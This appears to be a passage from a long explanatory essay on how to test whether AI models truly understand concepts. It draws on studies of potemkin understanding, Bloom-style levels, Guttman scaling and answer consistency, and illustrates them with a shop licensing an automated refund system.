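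People also fail on much easier questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", and 79 per cent of people chose it. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 per cent chose "colder". People's overall accuracy was 71 per cent, and 46 language models tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of scenario.

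Carelessness doesn't fully explain these results. In a second group of 70 people, getting a question wrong once multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.84. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite Lupyan's earlier finding that people who can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. This is very close to a potemkin, since the person gives the right rule and then misapplies it.

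People and models may not misunderstand in the same way. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the story mentions it for a reason and that the stew must be over the heat. This is a sensible way to read a story, even if it gives the wrong answer here. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, and point out that people can reconsider and see their mistake. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) also reports that models rely more heavily than people on verbal associations when describing abstract concepts, and that larger models came no closer to people.

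But the results undermine the claim that human misunderstandings are few. If changing coffee to stew can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a keystone for people might need a question for every kind of food. Short exams may work for people partly because examiners can count on them to notice their mistakes at work or ask a colleague.

### Newer models

The models in the 2025 experiments are all out of date now, but later work confirms that there is a gap between knowing a rule and using it, and that its size varies widely. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain perfectly how to compare decimals but then get comparisons such as 9.11 against 9.9 wrong. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a person in a story believes with how well they use that to predict or judge the person's behaviour.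 On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On a second benchmark, no gap was larger than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model was better at applying than at recognising. An examiner who used only the first benchmark would have judged these models much more harshly.

The pattern also appears in an engineering test of 12 models from October 2026. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, described steel beams and asked for several quantities, including a bending moment left in the beam after loading and unloading. In half the cases the load was more than the beam could bear, so this moment didn't exist and the right response was to say that the problem had no solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 calculated the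 maximum load correctly in all ten questions that asked only for that. Yet it rejected only one of 20 problems with overloaded beams. For a beam loaded 30 per cent beyond its limit, it wrote that the load was too great, but still gave a value for the moment and reported the problem as "solved".

On a new set of designs, Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether the load was possible, and it rejected every impossible one. But it approved the same designs in its full answers, so a keystone made only of such questions would have missed the problem. The format of the full answers may be partly responsible, since a single "solved" covered all the quantities and the others had valid values. Clearer instructions about when to decline helped on the original beams, but not consistently on new designs.

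The newest models did far better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests without rejecting any of the 70 possible ones. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, from Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, describes tests that altered the answers in multiple-choice questions. Recent models trained to reason lost much less accuracy than others, and a model's size was a poor predictor of how much it lost. So the 2025 potemkin rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current models. But Opus 5 had passed its keystone just as convincingly as Opus 5.5 had, and only the larger test showed a difference between them.

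### Can models tell a good definition from a bad one?

If a definition is to serve as a keystone, a system that passes should at least recognise a faulty one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. They made 2,678 of the false versions by removing a phrase and the rest by swapping words for related ones. They then asked five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, whether each definition was correct.

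| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

A system that rejected everything would average 50 per cent across correct and false definitions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning would score very well on a test containing only false definitions, but it also rejects five out of six correct ones. Most of the models often cited nonexistent faults when they rejected a correct definition. When Opus 4.6 accepted a false definition, it had often identified the problem but treated it as unimportant.

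Reasoning sometimes seemed to make models worse at rejecting false definitions. Ejaz and colleagues found 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare parts that stay idle until a failure occurs in a primary element. The false version left out "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it but put the missing words back in its explanation, which suggests that its knowledge of the concept kept it from detecting the omission.

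A knowledgeable reader could plausibly fail in this way, but 78 cases are weak evidence against reasoning. They make up less than 2 per cent of the false definitions, and the models without reasoning rejected so many definitions that at least one of them would usually reject any given one, good or bad. GPT-5.2 caught almost the same number of false definitions with and without reasoning, but accepted twice as many correct ones with it. Its explanations were also better with reasoning, and were sound every time in samples of 50 correct definitions it had accepted and 50 false ones it had rejected.

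The low acceptance rates may be due more to the question than to the models. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print contains the definition but not the term it defines. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets how a neural network is built and trained. A model shown this description without the word "hyperparameter" can hardly judge whether it is correct, so rejecting it is not obviously a mistake. Some of the false definitions are also close to acceptable. One, for "conversational", leaves out that the conversation is between a user and a system, and the researchers admit that people would find such omissions hard to spot.

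### A keystone for machines

To build a keystone for AI systems, an examiner would have to start from the mistakes that AI systems make. This would work only if those mistakes followed patterns, and some do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions. In one case, an exemption made a 59-year-old veteran eligible. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this case wrong on all three attempts, GPT-5-mini got it wrong on two, and GPT-5.4 got it right every time. A case that models from two companies get wrong is a good candidate for a keystone. At the refund desk, the shop could collect the complaints that earlier systems got wrong, group them by the mistake behind them, and include at least one from each group in its keystone.

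The keystone would need cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no, or a program that never gives refunds would pass. It would have to present each case as it arises on the job, with the full payment history and a refund to issue or refuse, since Opus 5 could correctly reject a beam in a short question and still approve it in a full answer. It would also have to repeat its questions, because a model may give several answers to the same case, while an interpretation gives only one.

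To show that the keystone works, the examiner would then have to take systems that pass it and test each one at length. The sample size is the number of systems, not the number of questions. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 passing systems misunderstand the concept, the examiner would need to test 59 and find no failures, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. That calculation assumes the 59 are a random sample of the systems the keystone will later be used to judge. But a few companies make most of the leading models, successive versions have much in common, and next year's models may fail in ways that none of this year's do.

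For a single shop with one system to license, a long test on its own complaints therefore costs less than proving a keystone. A short list of past mistakes is still useful, because the shop can reject a system that fails it before paying to mark 5,990 answers.

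## Whether levels of understanding form a ladder

The shop could try to ask fewer questions by asking only the hardest ones. If a system can work out how its rule on duplicate charges should change once the shop starts selling on instalments, it can surely spot a plain double payment, so perhaps nobody needs to ask about those.

This reasoning works if kinds of understanding form a *ladder*, a ranking in which a higher level implies the lower ones. Suppose a test has five levels with one question each. There are 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, but a ladder allows only six, from none right to all five right. The shop would then know from a grade of 3 that the system had answered the first three questions correctly and the last two incorrectly. The shop could also find the grade with at most three questions, by starting at level 3 and moving up or down. If each level needed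 5,990 clean answers, testing only the top level would take almost 24,000 fewer answers than testing all five.

### From reciting to reasoning

The best-known ranking of this kind is *Bloom's taxonomy*. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues devised it in 1956 to classify what teachers want students to be able to do. The version in common use today has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. An employee at the "remember" level can recite the definition of a duplicate charge, one at the "apply" level can use it to judge a new complaint, and one at the "create" level can write the shop's policy on instalments.

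Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose a more exact scale for understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for computing something. They start from Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding a thing means having a representation of it that one can manipulate, and their higher levels require harder manipulations. One of their two examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both exactly. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3.

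| Level | What the test-taker can do | Question about the GCD |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | What is GCD(24, 15)? |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the steps the algorithm takes on a given case | What is GCD(462, 948)? Show each step. |
| 3. Representation | Do levels 1 and 2, and write the procedure as code or exact instructions | Write a program that finds the GCD of any two whole numbers. |
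| 4a. Exemplification | Find a case that makes the algorithm behave in a given way, or report that there is none | Which x between 0 and 55 makes GCD(55, x) take the most steps, and how did you choose it? |
| 4b. Explanation | Explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Explain it intuitively to a student who struggles with algebra and remainders. |
| 5a. Extrapolation | Work out whether changing the algorithm or the input changes what happens, and find counterexamples | If x > y, does GCD(2x, y) always take more divisions than GCD(x, y)? |
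| 5b. Counterfactual reasoning | Explain in words what such a change does | Why do neighbouring Fibonacci numbers take the most steps? |

The answer to 4a is 34. Both 34 and 55 are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. Dividing a Fibonacci number by the one before it leaves the one before that as the remainder, so the remainders shrink as slowly as they can, which also answers 5b. The answer to 5a is no, because GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions and GCD(6, 2) takes one.

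The definitions leave some choices to the examiner. Let $f(x)$ be the right answer for input $x$, $A_E(x)$ the test-taker's answer, and $M(x)$ and $T(x)$ the memory and time that the algorithm needs. Level 1 requires that there are limits $M_0$ and $T_0$ such that

$$M(x) \leq M_0 \ \text{ and } \ T(x) \leq T_0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad A_E(x) = f(x).$$

Someone who can do only the easiest sums reaches "level 1" if the limits are low enough, so the label means little until the examiner states the limits.

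Reid and Vempala intend each level to be harder than the last, but they say that the levels "do not formally follow each other". The exception is level 3, which includes levels 1 and 2 by definition. A system that writes a perfect program but gets the sums wrong therefore hasn't reached level 3. This keeps the levels in order, but the examiner still has to set the sums before awarding level 3.

### Students and early GPT models

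To test the scale, Reid and Vempala recruited 34 students from algorithms courses. They dropped those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions, which left 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Each student answered five questions, one per level, about either Euclid's algorithm or the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the greatest flow through a network, such as water through pipes of limited width. Each answer scored between 0 and 2.

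Average scores fell at every step from the first question to the fifth. The doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on the last two questions, with no reliable difference on the first three. A ladder would produce these results, but so would five unrelated skills of increasing difficulty. Suppose 80 per cent of people can answer the level 4 question, 60 per cent can answer the level 5 one, and the two skills are independent. The average falls from level 4 to level 5, yet a fifth of the people who pass level 5 fail level 4.

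In the first version of the paper, Reid and Vempala (2024) also predicted that students would be more likely to answer a question correctly if they had answered the previous one correctly:

$$P(\text{right at } k \mid \text{right at } k-1) > P(\text{right at } k \mid \text{wrong at } k-1).$$

This is closer to a ladder, but it would also be true if some students were simply better at everything.

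Reid and Vempala gave the same surveys to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with 60 randomised versions that changed the numbers and networks. These models are long out of date, so only the pattern of their scores is still of interest. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students, but all three models did better at coding than at working out an answer step by step, while the students did the reverse. Reid and Vempala found that every version of GPT reliably supplied correct code, whether or not it had just executed the algorithm correctly, so a right answer at level 3 was almost no evidence of understanding at level 2.

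Their explanation is that code for famous algorithms is common in training data. People usually practise Euclid's algorithm on small numbers before they write it as a program, so a person's working program is good evidence that they can do the sums. A model's training data may include thousands of copies of the finished program but no example of anyone dividing 948 by 462. The coding task was also fairly easy, because in the randomised surveys the model only had to fill in a missing part of a program. A system that can run its own program doesn't need to do the division itself, so this gap may be harmless in practice.

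Another question shows a gap that code wouldn't obviously fill. The Ford-Fulkerson algorithm repeatedly looks for a route through the network with spare capacity, called an *augmenting path*, and sends as much flow along it as possible. Reid and Vempala asked for a network in which the algorithm finds exactly six such paths before it stops. An easy answer is to put six points between the start and the end and join each of them to both. Of the nine students who got this question, six gave that answer and three didn't attempt it. None of the networks the GPT models proposed needed six paths. Reid and Vempala conclude that the models couldn't manipulate their representation of networks to find a shortcut that students found easily.

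The models did better than the students on the other level 4a question, the one about 55. Only four of ten students gave a correct answer, while GPT-4 averaged 1.9 points out of 2 and GPT-4o got full marks. So one level 4a question couldn't substitute for another. GPT-3.5 also named 34 in five of twelve attempts, but gave poor reasons. In one attempt, it wrote that 34 and 55 have a common factor and then correctly gave their GCD as 1.

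### A test for ladders

Average scores can't establish a ladder, because a ladder is a claim about each test-taker's pattern of answers. In 1944 Louis Guttman proposed a way to check the patterns directly. In a perfect *Guttman scale*, anyone who gets a question right also gets every easier question right, so the total score reveals every answer. Few real tests are perfect, so the examiner counts the exceptions. A common method is to predict that someone with a score of 3 got the three easiest questions right and the rest wrong, and to count each answer that differs from the prediction as an error. The *coefficient of reproducibility* is then

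$$CR = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{responses}},$$

and researchers customarily ask for at least 0.90.

Suppose the shop writes a five-level test on duplicate charges. The test-taker has to judge a simple complaint (level 1), set out the steps (2), write the rule as a program (3), invent a complaint that would fool a cruder rule (4) and say what would change if customers paid in instalments (5). Five employees take the test, and one AI model takes five versions of it with different details. A tick marks a right answer.

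| Test-taker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | 0 |
| Employee B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 4 | 0 |
| Employee C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| Employee D | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 3 | 2 |
| Employee E | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Model, version 1 | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | 2 |
| Model, version 2 | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 | 2 |
| Model, version 3 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 3 | 2 |
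| Model, version 4 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 | 4 |
| Model, version 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | 0 |

The employees made two errors in 25 responses, for a coefficient of 0.92, so their scores are a fair summary of what each can do. The model made ten errors, for a coefficient of 0.60. It scored 3 on three versions of the test, with a different pattern of right and wrong answers each time. On version 4 it handled instalments but got the simple complaint wrong, an error that an examiner who asked only the hardest question would miss.

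The levels might still form a ladder for the model, but in a different order. The order that fits the model best starts with writing the program, followed by levels 4, 5, 1 and 2. This order reduces the errors to four and raises the coefficient to 0.84, which is still too low.

The coefficient is also too high when a test is easy. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its coefficient will average about 0.92 even though there is no ladder. Researchers therefore also compare the number of errors with the number that could have occurred given how easy each question was. This matters more as AI systems improve, because a strong model can pass the test for a ladder just by rarely giving a wrong answer.

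Even a genuine 0.92 is a poor basis for a licence. It means 8 per cent of the predicted answers are wrong, while the shop's limit for ridiculous answers was one in 2,000. To skip the easy questions safely, the shop would need to know how often systems that pass the hard question fail an easy one, and it can find that out only by asking many systems many easy questions.

### Evidence from larger tests

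Several groups have since sorted much larger sets of questions by level. For *STEMVerse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o assign 20,374 mathematics and science problems to Bloom's six levels, with graduate students checking a tenth of the labels. The team tested open models of up to 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Accuracy was generally low at the top levels, as expected if the levels form a ladder, but it was highest at "understand" rather than at "remember", the bottom level. Accuracy dropped at "apply" in biology, physics and chemistry, while in mathematics the models did well at "apply" and dropped at "analyse", where one model's accuracy fell from 54.3 to 34.0 per cent.

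This is weak evidence in either direction, because the problems at different levels aren't about the same things. They come from existing tests that range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. If a model passes a recall question about cells but fails an analysis question about quantum mechanics, the result doesn't show whether the levels form a ladder. To test that, an examiner has to ask about the same concept at every level, as Reid and Vempala did.

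Bloom's order may not even be an order of difficulty for people. *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared three early OpenAI models with students on 8,453 questions from online courses, and the middle levels were the hardest for both. This is plausible, since applying a theorem can be harder than evaluating a simple argument. The models' profiles across kinds of question also became more like the students' with each new model, with the correlation rising from 0.26 to 0.47.

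Some results nearly reverse the ranking. Guerra and Ernst (2025), in *Assessing LLMs for Front-end Software Architecture Knowledge*, asked GPT-4 Turbo about a way of organising the code of iPhone apps. It scored 83 per cent on remembering, the lowest of the six levels, and 100 per cent on both analysing and creating. But each level had only five to eight questions, and the 83 per cent comes from one wrong answer out of six. The marking may also have favoured the higher levels, because a request for a new feature has many acceptable answers, while a question about what a particular file does has few.

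The best recent evidence in favour of a ladder concerns depth of factual detail. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) tested five leading models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Each line of questioning started with common knowledge, then followed up on something the model had mentioned, asking first for textbook detail and then for what a professional would know. Accuracy was 92 to 100 per cent on common knowledge, 52 to 84 per cent at textbook level and 17 to 77 per cent at professional level. Models reached the professional questions in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. They did worse on those questions than on the textbook ones in 18 combinations and about the same in the other.

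Sheppert turns these results into a single grade. If $A(i)$ is the accuracy at depth $i$, the chance of getting as far as depth $d$ without a mistake is

$$S(d) = A(1) \times A(2) \times \dots \times A(d),$$

and the grade, called expected valid depth, is the sum of $S(d)$ over all the depths tested. A model with accuracies of 80, 50 and 50 per cent has values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so its grade is 1.4. The real grades ran from 3.45 to 7.55. The model that came first in medicine came only third in quantum computing, so a grade for depth in one subject doesn't transfer to another.

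Sheppert's results can't show whether a model that failed an easy question would have answered the harder follow-up correctly, because a wrong answer ends that line of questioning. As in the student survey, falling accuracy shows only that deeper questions are harder on average. A ladder would also require that a right answer to a deeper question guarantee right answers to the shallower ones before it.

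### Ability inversion

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *ability inversion* for the pattern that would not occur if levels of understanding formed a ladder. A model looks strong on tasks that people consider advanced but is unreliable at basic operations, such as counting and simple symbol manipulation, that people perform consistently once they understand the rules.

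The term is useful, but Fang and colleagues add little evidence that today's models fit it. The studies they cite for these failures date from 2024, and they didn't test any models. They sorted 15,934 research papers by the abilities each one studied, using a three-layer scheme that runs from memory and attention up to planning and moral reasoning. The layers reflect the order in which people develop these abilities and which abilities seem to support others. They acknowledge that building the scheme doesn't independently validate those dependencies.

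The word "inversion" also implies that the human order is the correct one. A child who could prove theorems but couldn't count would be astonishing, because people learn to count first and use counting to learn the rest. A model learns from whatever text its developers collect, in no such order, so being better at proofs than at counting shows only that its abilities are uneven.

### What people find hard and what models get wrong

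The shop's staff will decide which complaints look easy enough to leave to the system. This is safe only if the system seldom fails on complaints that people find easy.

In 2024 it was not safe to assume that a model that could answer hard questions could also answer easier ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each question by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, so human difficulty was a useful guide, but they also failed some very easy questions while solving very hard ones. No LLaMA model got even 60 per cent of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions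 of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found only one safe region, in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, so human review didn't make up for the mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning, as the leading models now do. Later work includes some of these, and the mismatch it finds is mostly more welcome. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave real exam questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and compared the results with how hard students had found the same questions.

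| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for students and for models | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

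The correlations are low largely because the models found so many of the students' hardest questions easy. The models rarely failed together on a question that students found easy. For competition-style mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a similar correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and the difficulty that 35 models had with 2,000 questions.

This is only partly reassuring. An easy question counts as a failure in the last column only if more than half of the models got it wrong, so a question that only the shop's own model got wrong would not appear there. Exam questions also resemble training data, and less familiar tasks reveal stranger gaps. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in word puzzles with spelling rules, 83.4 per cent of people got "loll" but models missed it 98.3 per cent of the time.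 Models also missed "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time, although they obviously have both words in their vocabulary.

Newer models seem to fail in ways more like people do. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models including two versions of GPT-5.6 on Dutch word puzzles, and both models and people found familiar answers easier. The strong models' wrong answers usually still fitted one or two of the clues, as did the best human solver's. The best models also now get nearly all of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right.

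So the shop's staff could reasonably use their own sense of difficulty to guess where a current system will do well, but not to decide which complaints need no testing. They also shouldn't assume that the system will get wrong the cases they argue about. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools studies of AI systems marking students' short answers, found no reliable link between human markers disagreeing on a question and the systems marking it badly. The systems also had difficulty with some questions that people marked consistently.

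### Levels as a checklist

Someone who likes levels can give up the ladder and keep the levels. Apart from building levels 1 and 2 into the definition of level 3, Reid and Vempala don't claim that a higher level guarantees the lower ones. An examiner can use their list as a reminder of what to test and report a separate result for each item. Suppose two systems have these profiles:

| Task | System X | System Y |
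|---|---|---|
| Judge a complaint under the current rules | 99% | 90% |
| Explain the decision to a customer | 70% | 98% |
| Work out what a new rule would change | 60% | 95% |

Y has the higher average and is far better at the tasks that usually count as deep. But the shop's standard for issuing £50 refunds was 94 per cent, and only X meets it. The shop could license X to issue refunds, have employees write the explanations, and suspend the licence whenever the rules change. It might use Y to help draft the new rules. A single level for each system would hide these differences, and if the shop assumed that a higher level implied the lower ones, it would wrongly license Y to issue refunds.

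A checklist needs more questions than a ladder would, because the examiner has to test every skill the licence depends on. But it lets the shop ignore skills the licence doesn't need and set a lower standard where mistakes do little harm. For example, a clumsy explanation harms the shop less than a wrong refund.

An examiner whose list includes "what would change if" also has a reason to write questions that a random sample of past complaints leaves out, such as questions about instalments before the shop has offered any. If the system fails them, the shop knows to withdraw the licence before the first instalment plan goes on sale. If the system passes, the shop has evidence about instalments but still has to test it on two lamps and a temporary hold.

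## How consistent models are on the same concept

Asking a system about a temporary hold once may not be enough either. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. A small change in how a customer phrases a complaint can also change the answer. *Consistency* means giving the right answer on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

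### Two systems with the same average

Suppose the shop is comparing two systems that each judge 90 per cent of complaints correctly. SLIPS has a 90 per cent chance of being right about any complaint, whatever it involves. GAPS is always wrong about temporary holds, which make up a tenth of complaints, and always right about everything else. The shop runs every complaint through each system ten times:

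| | SLIPS | GAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Complaints it gets right at least once | almost 100% | 90% |
| Complaints it gets right all ten times | 35% | 90% |

If $p$ is the average accuracy, the chance that two tries at a randomly chosen complaint are both right is

$$P(\text{both right}) = p \times P(\text{second right} \mid \text{first right}).$$

This equals $p^2$ only if the tries are independent, meaning that a right answer on the first try doesn't change the chance of a right answer on the second. For independent tries, the chance of $k$ right answers in a row is $p^k$, so the chance that SLIPS gives ten right answers in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. With GAPS, a right first answer means that the complaint doesn't involve a hold, so every later answer will be right too.

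Most real systems fall between these two. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, write $A_q$ for the chance that a model gets question $q$ right on one try. The rates of being right every time and at least once are then averages over all the questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[A_q^k] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[1 - (1 - A_q)^k].$$

To estimate the chance that a system answers a question correctly $k$ times in a row, an examiner should take all possible sets of $k$ recorded tries and find the share that contain only right answers. If the system is right on 8 tries out of 10, the estimate for five in a row is $\binom{8}{5}/\binom{10}{5} = 56/252$, or 22 per cent. Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ gives $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

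Both systems get about 100 complaints in every thousand wrong, so consistency doesn't change how many wrong decisions the shop should expect in a month. But the shop can eliminate GAPS's mistakes by excluding temporary holds from its licence, while no exclusion would help with SLIPS. Dishonest customers can also exploit inconsistency by trying again. If SLIPS wrongly grants one false claim in ten, someone who sends the same false claim five times has a 41 per cent chance of at least one refund.

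Differences like these are common among real models. Faghih and colleagues reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning and gave them to more than twenty models, many of them small. They found 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points. In 53 per cent of these pairs, one model more often got all five wordings of a question right, while the other more often got at least one right. In the most extreme case, two versions of Meta's Llama had almost identical averages, but one was 10.0 points ahead on the stricter measure and 9.3 points behind on the looser one.

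Rewording a question also changed the results more than repeating it. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the question was worded the same way and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was worded differently. An examiner who repeats each question in the same words will therefore tend to overestimate how consistent a system will be with real customers.

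### Ten grids for one rule

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles made of coloured grids to measure consistency. Each puzzle, called a task, shows three grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. In one task, the rule is that objects inside a yellow rectangle turn green. Other tasks involve the same concept, inside and outside, but have different rules. The researchers created 100 tasks for each of 16 concepts.

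They tested eight reasoning models whose weights are public, so the leading commercial models weren't included. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, had an accuracy of 63.48 per cent. This is the share of the 16,000 individual grids that it got right, averaged over three runs, and a grid counted as right only if every cell was correct. We can therefore compare its results with two extremes that have the same accuracy:

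| | At least one of ten grids right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Every try independent | over 99.9% of tasks | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.21% | 23.17% |
| Complete grasp of some rules and none of the others | 63.48% | 63.48% |

The first row assumes that the model has a 63.48 per cent chance of solving each grid, which makes its chance of solving a whole task $0.6348^{10}$, or about 0.011. The model solved whole tasks far more often than that, so its successes clustered within tasks. But in about 70 per cent of tasks it got some grids right and others wrong, which would never happen if it grasped each rule either completely or not at all. In these mixed tasks, it got about 58 per cent of the grids right.

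Variation in difficulty between tasks could produce similar figures, so they do not establish that the model half-understood most of the rules. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of solving each grid in 40 per cent of the tasks and a 42.5 per cent chance in the rest, and that its tries within a task are independent. It would solve 63.5 per cent of grids on average, and all ten grids in 24 per cent of tasks.

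The model may also have had an incomplete rule, such as one that works for one rectangle but not for two, or it may have had the right rule and miscopied a cell. Answers it didn't finish within its length limit also counted as wrong, even if it was heading toward the right answer. Comparing the three runs grid by grid would help distinguish incomplete rules from copying mistakes, since an incomplete rule should fail on the same grids each time, while copying mistakes should appear on different ones.

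Faulty puzzles probably explain little of the inconsistency. A second check of all 1,600 tasks found only four invalid, and the models between them solved all ten grids in 68.88 per cent of tasks. Accuracy did, however, depend heavily on the concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83 per cent of grids right for "center" but only 33 per cent for "count".

### Easy questions, every time

The best current models are much more accurate than this on easy questions, but they aren't completely consistent either. Humanity's First Exam, collected by Kelly and colleagues, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To pass a family,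 a model has to get all four versions right on repeated tries.

The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of answers right on a single try, and they could solve every family if allowed several tries. But when they had to be right every time, they passed only 85.8 per cent of families on average. Their scores ranged from 80.5 per cent to 92.4 per cent, with Faisal reporting the highest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the other models did far worse. Across all 18, the gap between the share of families solved with several tries and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

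The five best models failed about 14 per cent of families. They would have failed only 2 to 4 per cent if they had failed completely on a few families and been perfect on the rest, so their mistakes were spread across many families that they could also get right. Choosing questions that some model had already failed probably inflates these rates, as it does the single-try figures.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58 per cent), so questions with pictures produced about twice as many mistakes on average as text questions. A refund system that reads payment records as text would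 avoid most of these mistakes, but one that also accepts customers' screenshots of their bank statements might not.

### Answers that should agree

Consistency can also involve different questions with logically connected answers. A system that judges it plausible for a person to breathe should judge it plausible for a dentist to breathe, since every dentist is a person. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that systems built on language models often judged the plausibility of events inconsistently across a hierarchy of more and less general concepts. These experiments first appeared in 2021 and used models such as RoBERTa, which are now very old, so the method is more interesting than the result.

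The examiner has to choose the connections carefully. A person could plausibly knit a jumper but a newborn baby could not, even though a baby is a person. Breathing works as a test because all living people do it. The shop could ask whether a monthly renewal is ever a duplicate of the previous month's payment, and then about a gym membership that renews every month. If the system answers "never" to the general question but calls the gym payment a duplicate, one of its answers must be wrong.

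Like other checks of a model against itself, this one misses any mistake the model makes consistently. For example, GAPS could output the rule that every hold is a duplicate and then apply it perfectly to each one.

### Missing understanding or a lapse?

An AI system that applies a concept inconsistently may lack the concept, or it may have the concept and apply it unreliably, like an employee who understands duplicate charges but misreads a statement at the end of a long shift. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s to describe speakers of a language.

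Inconsistency alone doesn't show that understanding is missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give the same answer only about 85 per cent of the time when a question about values is reworded. Of the nine models tested, one gave the same answer about 90 per cent of the time and the other eight always did. It would be wrong to infer from these figures that people lack values and models have them, though questions about values are a special case because they may have no correct answer.

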